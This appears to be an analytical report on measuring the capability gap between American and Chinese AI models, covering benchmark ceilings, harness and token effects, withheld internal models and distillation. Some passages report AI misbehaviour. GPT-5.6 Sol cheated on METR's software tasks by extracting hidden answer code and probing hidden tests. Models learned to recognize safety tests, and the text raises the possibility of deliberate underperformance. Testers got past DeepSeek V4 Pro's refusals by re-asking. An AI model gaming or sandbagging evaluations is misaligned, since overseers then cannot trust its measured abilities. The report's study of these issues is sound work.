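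Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, made the most specific criticism. They attribute the large gap to the last three tests in the table and find fault with each. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. PortBench is private. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking. On Epoch's index, they see a gap of three to seven months since R1. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

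CAISI says it committed to its list of tests in advance. If so, it did not pick out DeepSeek's worst results afterward. But committing in advance does not prevent an agency from building the list around abilities at which it already expects American models to do well.

CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model properly. This is good evidence for question-answering tests but weaker evidence for PortBench and the hacking challenges. Those tests require a model to use tools over many steps, and a fault in the tool set-up would not affect the score on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

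Neither safeguard lets an outsider check PortBench, but the case for a wide gap doesn't depend on it. Based on average scores, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 4.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on PortBench, 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.2 times on the hacking challenges. CAISI does not seem to have inflated American models' scores on ARC-AGI-2. It gave GPT-5.5 79 percent and Opus 4.6 63 percent, below the official scores of 85 and about 69 percent cited in a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* The UK AI Security Institute ran 70 narrow cyber tests and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Going by release dates, that is a lag of five to eight and a half months.

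The two institutes have also used a public test together. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in exploiting them. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A Chinese laboratory can repeat the test on Kimi K3 but cannot easily repeat it on the American models, because the institutes switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions.

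An overall figure also depends on how much hard tasks count. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single number doesn't show which abilities are being compared. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap gives five domains equal weight. Equal weighting is defensible, but a government that cares mainly about science or mainly about hacking would get a different figure from the same table.

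### How quickly a test expires

A test stops being useful for comparing AI models once it is too easy for them. Cloutier and colleagues recount that the older tests became too easy for the best models when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, replaced grade-school word problems. By May 2026 the AIME had become too easy as well. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 solved every problem on a practice version and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent.

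GPT-5.5 cannot improve on a perfect score, so every further problem a Chinese model solves reduces the difference in scores. GLM-5.2 reached 98.6 percent in July. When the leading model already has the maximum score, its rival will appear to catch up even if the real gap is growing.

Analysts can avoid this by changing tests. Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three eras, each with its own tests. They find that open models catch up with each era's first closed model in about half the time they needed in the era before. But the choice of tests and starting models affects this trend, and they say they picked the tests partly by personal taste.

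### The direction of the error

Ceilings and leakage usually make the rival look closer than it is, because a ceiling limits the stronger model first and a leaked answer helps the weaker model more. A small difference on an easy public test is therefore weak evidence that the rival has caught up. Neither a ceiling nor leakage to both sides would create a large difference, so a large one on a public test such as ExploitBench is much better evidence that the rival is still behind. A test can still overstate the gap if only the leader has seen the questions, as may have happened with FrontierMath, or if the tester favors abilities at which the leader is strong.

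## How the way a model is run changes its score

Even on a hard test with no leaked questions, a model's score depends partly on how the model is run. Testers have to write the instructions, connect the model to software, decide how long it may work and choose whether to leave its safeguards on. Elicitation means making these choices so that the model shows its full ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another on the same day.

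### Prompts and surrounding software

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the model's developer that asked for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. With it, GLM-5.2 came within 1.5 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a clear American lead in mathematics.

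The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, passes the task to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary.

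| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. It changed the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by only 3 on the other harness, so its effect depends on the harness. The best run with OpenAI's features also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

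OpenAI had found the problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed a larger effect. OpenAI was better placed to find the cause because it had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available.

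Comparisons between models can mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which The Next Web had also repeated. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the headline suggested.

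Using one harness for every model avoids this mistake but doesn't guarantee equal elicitation, because a minimal harness may suit one model and handicap another. A government that wants to know what a rival's model could do for its developers needs results from the rival's best set-up.

### Tokens and attempts

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers limit how many a model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the limit on its hacking tasks raises the success rate by about the same number of points. AISI has often used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time. It acknowledges that both this limit and the simple scaffold make models look less capable than they are.

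AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. At an 80 percent chance of success, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI notes that a score still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

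The benefit of extra tokens varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six American models much larger token budgets than usual on five tests outside hacking. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, though this was measured on only 12 problems, and by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They barely changed on a medical test or on the software test SWE-Bench Pro. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every period it examined.

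Newer models generally gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a small limit applied to both sides can hide more of the leader's ability than of the rival's. But raising the limit doesn't always change the measured lead. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models matched the same American models on narrow hacking tasks whether the limit was 2.5 million or 50 million tokens.

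Allowing more attempts also raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they did not. The higher figure is sensible for an attacker, who can see whether an attack has worked and try again, and the lower one for a scientist with an open question, who has no known answer to check against. On the medical test, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so more work can lower a score if only the last answer counts.

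Developers can make a model look closer to its competitors by letting it use more tokens in tests. According to *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. He still put the model a median of six months behind the best closed models.

### Safeguards and hosting

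A safeguard lowers a capability score when it makes a model refuse a task, because the tester records a failure. CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading American models using versions without system-level safeguards, such as filters that run outside the model. It did not remove the refusals trained into the models. Open-weight Chinese models don't come with those outside filters when a customer runs them on its own servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks set by AISI, the British institute, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

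Switching off the filters is the right way to measure the most that the leader's model can do. But a rival that buys ordinary access gets the model with its filters on, so the score with filters off overstates the hacking ability the rival would gain.

Hosting means the computers and settings used to run a model. Operators often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can reduce its ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at lower precision because the developer appeared to offer the same version to its users. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing published scores. It warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

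### Three results from one set of runs

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

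METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours at a 50 percent chance of success (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

The choice also affects the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR used other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. The usual rule may be too strict, because a model that cheats on a task might be able to solve it without cheating, but counting cheating as success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. METR also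 says that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on hacking before Moonshot AI's promised deadline for releasing the model's weights. They ran only some tests because of how the model was hosted.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models scored 76 percent.

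The other test, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

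Some steps are much harder than others, so these averages don't mean that Kimi K3 has 60 percent of the American models' ability. In AISI's earlier runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from too little hacking skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. The network also has no active defenders, so the test is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

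The institutes used only ExploitBench to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, but used more tests for the other models, so they give Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. That interval can't show how the model would do on kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out.

The institutes disabled system-level safeguards on the American models only. This probably did little to disadvantage Kimi K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Imperfect elicitation is a more serious concern, since the ARC-AGI-3 results show that changing the harness alone can change a score by more than 30 points. Even so, two quite different tests showed Kimi K3 well behind, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had fairly close ExploitBench scores in CAISI's own assessment (21 percent) and the joint one (24 percent). The evidence for a real gap in hacking is strong, but the gap's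 exact size is uncertain.

The Decoder suggests a reason unrelated to testing. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot AI had put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

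### Models that recognize a test

A model could also score low because it holds back on purpose. To do this only during tests, it would have to recognize them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports on experiments in which Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing such tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80 percent on this measure.

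A model's ability to recognize these tests of behavior doesn't show that it would deliberately fail a mathematics or hacking test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, but the model cheated to try to score higher. A developer could in principle train a model to underperform, for example because its government wanted to conceal its progress. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security properties in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

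A rival's low score is less reassuring if the model could have hidden abilities, though this possibility is no reason to doubt a high score. A tester with the model's weights can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises far more than the brief training should explain, the model probably had the ability already. A tester with ordinary customer access has fewer ways to check.

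### How unequal elicitation distorts the gap

Apart from cheating, leaked answers and luck, a score is a lower bound on what a model can do. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the gap. If the true abilities are L for the leader and R for the rival, and testing misses l of one and r of the other, then:

measured gap = (L − l) − (R − r) = (L − R) + (r − l)

Suppose the leader's model has a true score of 60 and the rival's has a true score of 50. If a tester gets 58 and 43, the gap looks like 15 points instead of 10. If the tester gets 52 and 49, it looks like 3. If both scores were too low by the same amount, the gap would still be correct.

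Measured in months, the error can be larger than the lead itself. By AISI's figures for hacking, one model could have a horizon of two hours at the small token limit and 14 hours at the large one, a difference of 2.8 doublings. AISI estimates that horizons measured at the small limit double every 4.7 months, so two identical models tested at different limits would seem 13 months apart. If horizons doubled 60 percent faster, as AISI's results at the larger limit suggest for recent models, the false lead would still be about eight months. An analyst who takes the two scores from separate publications could easily make this mistake, though no careful agency would use such different limits in one comparison.

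A government can usually get better performance out of its own country's models. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex software and access to the raw reasoning of the model being evaluated, and American developers let CAISI test models without their external filters. Chinese developers may give their own government similar help. AISI did not tailor its elicitation to the Chinese models it tested, and says it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. Open weights reduce this disadvantage, because testers can choose the hardware and follow the developer's published settings, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

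Chinese testers have less access to closed American models, since they normally see only the public versions with safeguards on. If testing leads each government to underestimate the other's models, the United States will overestimate its lead and China will underestimate it.

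## Models that outsiders have not tested

Even a well-run test understates the gap if it leaves out the leader's best model. In July 2026, CAISI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with several American models, including GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from general release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 19 points and Mythos Preview by 36, nearly twice as much.

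| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap to GPT-5.5 | Gap to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% | 19 | 36 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 31 | 26 |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 36 | 38 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% | 6 | 14 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 5 | 9 |

The other tests don't show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, but within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, but Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent there. ExploitBench is the only one of CAISI's nine tests on which the withheld model clearly beat every public model in the comparison. Leaving it out would badly mislead a government worried about hacking, but would hardly change an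 estimate of the overall gap.

By the time CAISI published these figures, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Fable 5 at 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Mythos Preview at an estimated 161. The public could therefore already use a model with about the same general ability as Mythos Preview, but with filters that blocked advanced hacking requests.

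### Why developers hold models back

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Testing periods have since become much shorter. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests.

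Developers keep other models private because tests show they are too risky to sell, even though these can be their most capable models. Mythos Preview showed a large jump in hacking ability. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with hacking and weapons-related abilities.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a model from outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that competitors can learn about a new training run from details of an internal model, well before its release. A developer may also earn more by using a model for its own research than by selling it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave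 a clear answer expected companies to keep models internal if they could do AI research, and a fifth expected a public release. One expected companies to use their largest models only to train cheaper ones for sale, partly because competitors could learn from the answers of any model on the market.

A developer could also publish a hidden model's work without releasing the model. If the work were mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, outsiders could verify them without trusting the developer. But the proofs wouldn't show how many problems the model had failed to solve, how many attempts it had needed or what the computing had cost, so outsiders couldn't turn them into a score comparable with a Chinese model's.

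### How far ahead internal models are

*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the only direct estimate in months. Buck guesses that seeing 2.5 months into the future would teach him as much as joining a frontier AI company. The median answer from the company staff he has asked is similar. The figure measures the value of inside information, including safety methods and how far particular managers can be trusted, so it isn't an estimate of how far ahead the models are. Buck hears more industry gossip than most outsiders, so a government analyst might gain more than 2.5 months.

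Published dates give a more direct measure:

| Model | Earliest evidence | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished the main training run | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project known as Q* existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | METR received a version on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 | UK AISI began testing on 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
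| Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research received a version on 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio began testing on 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff had access on 24 February 2026 | None, but the similar Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |

The dates for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck and Anders, and those for Mythos Preview come from scaling01. Most of the others come from miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and checked only some. The intervals don't all measure the same thing. The ten months for o1 is probably too long, because the project that existed in November 2023 was not yet a finished model. The intervals for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the two Opus models are minimums, because a developer has a model before giving it to outside testers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI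 appear to have used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 internally before release, but gives no durations.

The delay seems to have shrunk after 2024. Buck and Anders attribute this to competition, which makes it costly to keep a finished model off the market. They expect the delay to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its competitors. Mythos Preview may be an early case of this, although scaling01 warns that the model staff used in February may not have been exactly the one Anthropic announced on 7 April.

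To correct the lead for internal models, an analyst needs to know the delay on both sides:

true lead = lead between released models + leader's delay − rival's delay

If released American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, but American developers hold their models for 3.5 months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for one, the best existing models are 8.5 months apart. The extra 2.5 months is the difference between the two delays, and there is little evidence about how long Chinese developers wait. American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 guesses could add about a month to the lead.

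Including a hidden model in a comparison widens the gap in points but may not lengthen the lead in months. The lead is measured from when the leader reached the rival's present level, so a model far above that level doesn't change it. For this reason, Mythos Preview made no difference to scaling01's estimate that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind. A lead of a few months is therefore compatible with a 36-point gap on ExploitBench.

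The hidden model matters more for how long the rival will need to catch up with it. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90 percent range was about nine to 14 months. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on converting scores from Anthropic's own version of the index to Epoch's.

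### What each government can see

Governments can get access to their own developers' models earlier than to those of rival countries. Miclchen records that CAISI had one week with Opus 4.5 before its release and one week with Opus 4.6. According to Import AI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that American laboratories submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. AISI planned to wait for Kimi K3's public weights before running its usual comparison, and the joint American and British test in July was only a partial substitute. China likewise has no early access to American models, and it cannot download the weights of closed models after their release.

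Even the US government may not see every model developed in the US, because testing before release covers only models that a company intends to release. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code calls for information on how developers have used their models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. They suggest that developers report scores on a few tests after every major internal update, and at least every 90 days. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about 3.5 points in 90 days, so even these reports could be somewhat out of date.

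A developer may not know how capable its own internal models are. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether companies assess internal models as thoroughly as those they release.

Publishing more would reduce the uncertainty but could make the competition worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal use, competitors might speed up their own internal research. To avoid this, they suggest that companies send the sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted third parties. Confidential reports would help an American regulator supervise American companies but would not reduce a Chinese official's uncertainty.

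American estimates of Chinese models' abilities depend heavily on open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers, which it could not do with a closed model. Most leading Chinese models are open, but Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3-Max, though it has published those of smaller Qwen models, and ByteDance sells its main Doubao models as a service.

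Outsiders can still buy access to such models and test them. But they have to send their questions to the developer's servers, which could expose a private test like PortBench. The developer could also recognize a tester's account and give that account a different version of the model. If more Chinese developers closed their best models and CAISI kept testing only downloaded weights, it would be comparing new American models with older or weaker Chinese ones, so the American lead it measured would grow even if the true lead did not.

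### Chips, power and release dates

An analyst who can't test a model can still estimate how large a model its developer could have trained. Suppose satellite images and power contracts show a data center drawing 100 megawatts, and each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The center can then run about 71,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 90 days of training comes to:

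71,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

This is an upper limit for that center over those 90 days. The developer may have spent half the time answering customers' requests, which would halve the figure. It may also have rented chips abroad, which would not affect its power use at home. The limit is still useful, because a developer without enough computing power can't have trained a very large model in secret. The number of chips also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which test scores don't measure.

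But computing power is a poor guide to ability. Buck and Anders note that open models aren't far behind closed ones even though their developers train them with less computing power and worse data. Size isn't a reliable guide either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Scaling01 cites a remark by Michael Truell, head of the software company Cursor, that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion. If that is right, Kimi K3 is almost twice as large as these American models but only roughly as capable.

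Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal models. Models often do better when they use more tokens, so a sudden rise in that share would suggest that the developer's internal capabilities had grown, even without a new model. Satellite images can't show how a developer divides its chips between customers and its own researchers.

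Release dates allow a rough guess about what a developer has now, though the guess fails when progress comes in jumps. Scaling01 found that Moonshot AI's best ECI score was rising by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, the company would probably have had a model about 3.5 points better three months after Kimi K3, whether or not it had released one.

### What distillation may already have transferred

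China may already have some of the capability that the United States might consider sharing. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and sent them through resellers that removed identifying data. They also allegedly used some of their prompts to make a model narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the provider normally hides.

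The agencies also said that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot AI had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The agencies judged that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of directing them.

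China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies' own reports showed them extensively distilling Chinese models. The full statement is in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and that Moonshot AI declined to comment. The Commerce Ministry mostly defended distillation as legitimate and did not address the claims about individual companies.

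The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly good, since the agencies named models, dates and methods, and Anthropic has reported tracing distillation requests to Chinese laboratories. The evidence on how much it helped is much weaker. In July, researchers told the South China Morning Post that the US government had not supported its claim about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies' later account was more detailed, but token counts measure how much text a company collected and are weak evidence of how much its model improved. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny part of the total, though good examples of reasoning can matter far more than their share suggests.

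Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Training a model of Kimi K3's size normally takes months, so Fable 5's answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of its training. Older American models could have contributed throughout.

Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the fastest Chinese laboratories had improved more quickly than American ones since about August to October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but scaling01 lists other possible explanations: following is easier than leading, the index rewards skills that developers can train for directly, and the comparison selected the two fastest Chinese laboratories.

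American officials draw different conclusions from the accusation that Chinese companies distill American models. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that distillation threatened to close the gap, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. On the day the agencies published the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because copying alone could close a gap without reversing it. But by saying "never", Bessent assumes that Chinese laboratories add nothing of their own. A laboratory can start from copied answers and improve on them with its own training, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer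 can check the results.

Chinese models' scores already reflect whatever their developers gained by distilling American models, but they don't show how much of that ability the developers could have produced alone. Buck and Anders argue that distillation makes the gap between models smaller than the gap between the methods used to build them. If so, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to American models might fall further behind than its latest score suggests. Withholding a model has a similar effect, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't query.

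The agencies' proposed defense would also make it harder for China to measure the gap. They advised American companies to secretly and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, while informing legitimate researchers. A Chinese institute that sends thousands of test questions through an ordinary account could look much like a distiller. If it received deliberately worse answers, it would underestimate the American model and therefore the gap.

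## How much a transfer narrows the lead

Even a government that knows the exact size of its lead can't tell from that alone how much a transfer would narrow it. The effect also depends on how the shared model compares with what the rival already has. The simple illustration below, which doesn't come from a published study, shows how these two factors combine.

### Three models on one timeline

Place three AI models on a line on which each step is one month of progress at the leader's usual pace. L is the leader's best model, S is the model it might share, and R is the rival's best. The lead is L − R. If the rival receives S and can use it fully, its best model moves from R to S, so:

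narrowing = S − R, or zero if R is already above S

Suppose officials estimate that L is 24, S is 20 and R is 16. The lead is eight months, and sharing S would shorten it by four months. The table shows what happens if one of the estimates is wrong.

| True situation | L | S | R | Lead before | Narrowing | Share of lead lost | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are right | 24 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
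| The rival is stronger | 24 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 4 |
| The leader is stronger | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 8 |
| The rival is weaker | 24 | 20 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 64% | 4 |
| The rival has passed S | 24 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 |

If testers failed to get the full ability out of the rival's model, it may really be at 18. Sharing S then narrows the lead by two months instead of four, and the officials have overestimated the loss. If the leader's companies have an unreleased model at 28, sharing S still narrows the lead by four months, but that is only a third of the lead, a smaller share than the officials estimated. If easy or leaked tests inflated the rival's scores and its model is really at 13, sharing S removes seven months of an 11-month lead, and the officials have underestimated the loss.

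The lead after the transfer is four months in three of these rows, although R is different in each. A rival that starts below S ends up at S, which leaves the leader L − S ahead. A government that only wants to be at least four months ahead on the day after the transfer therefore needs to know how capable its own two models are, but hardly needs to measure the rival's. It needs R to work out how much of its lead it is giving up.

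This holds only for a finished model. If the leader instead sells chips that move the rival three months ahead of its current position, the remaining lead is L − R − 3. That is five months if R is 16 and three if R is 18, so an error in estimating R causes an equally large error in the estimate of the remaining lead.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored 158.67 and Kimi K3 scored 157.33. If the United States had given China the weights of GPT-5.5 that month, the best Chinese score would have risen by 1.34 points. At 14 points a year, that would have narrowed a lead of 4.4 months by a little over one month. At the low end of Epoch's interval for Kimi K3, the transfer would have narrowed a lead of 6.6 months by 3.4 months. At the high end, Kimi K3 would already have been better than GPT-5.5, so the transfer would not have narrowed the lead.

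These figures treat the American scores as exact, and they average over all fields. In hacking, GPT-5.5 would probably have been more useful to China than they suggest, since it scored about 41 percent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent.

### Uncertainty alone raises the expected cost

Suppose the leader considers sharing an older model, with S at 17, and knows that R is 16. The transfer would narrow the lead by one month. Now suppose officials think R is equally likely to be 12, 16 or 20. The average is still 16, but the narrowing would be five months if R is 12, one month if it is 16 and zero if it is 20. The expected narrowing is now two months, twice as much as before, only because officials are less sure of R.

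Uncertainty about the rival's capability raises the expected narrowing because the narrowing can't fall below zero. If the expected narrowing is one month and the rival turns out to be four months weaker than expected, the transfer narrows the lead by four months more, but if the rival is four months stronger, it narrows the lead by only one month less. Stock options are worth more when share prices are volatile for the same reason.

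The effect of uncertainty about R depends on which model the leader shares. With S at 20, the same three possibilities for R (12, 16 and 20) give a narrowing of eight, four and zero months. The average is four, the same as if R were surely 16. Uncertainty about R increases the expected narrowing only if the rival could be either ahead of the shared model or behind it. It therefore matters most for older models, which look the safest to share. Sharing a model at 14 would not narrow the lead if R were surely 16, but across the three possibilities it narrows the lead by two-thirds of a month on average.

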